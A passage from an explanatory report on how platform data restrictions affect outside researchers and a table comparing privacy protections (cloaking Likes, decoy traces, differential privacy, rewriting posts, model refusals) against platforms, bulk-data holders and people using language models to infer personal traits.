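Much of the burden of platforms' data restrictions has fallen on outside researchers. Many of the studies described so far used data that Twitter or Facebook made available at the time. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts. It offers a replacement to approved researchers. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for internal data from the largest platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly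 for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Platforms can still repeat the 2013 study on their current users, but outside researchers need permission to get the data required to check what such a study could find.

The protections differ most in whom they can stop.

| Protection | The platform | A third party with bulk data | A stranger with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaking Likes | Works if the platform offers it, but fades as new Likes arrive | No effect on existing copies | No effect on what is public |
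| Adding misleading traces | Can fool a model that has not adapted | Can fool a model that has not adapted | Little tested, and a human reader may see the decoys |
| Differential privacy | Doesn't stop predictions about users | Hides individual records in published statistics, not the patterns | Doesn't stop predictions from public posts |
| Rewriting posts | Leaves clicks, contacts and messages | Protects new posts only | Cut correct inferences by a third to three fifths with the best methods |
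| Refusal by model providers | No effect on its own models | Avoidable with open-weight models | Stops casual users if the model does refuse |
| Closed interfaces and private Likes | No effect | Makes new collection harder | Hides Likes, but not public posts |
| Removing sensitive targeting options | Its own click predictions continue | Advertisers lose the labels but can use proxies | No effect |
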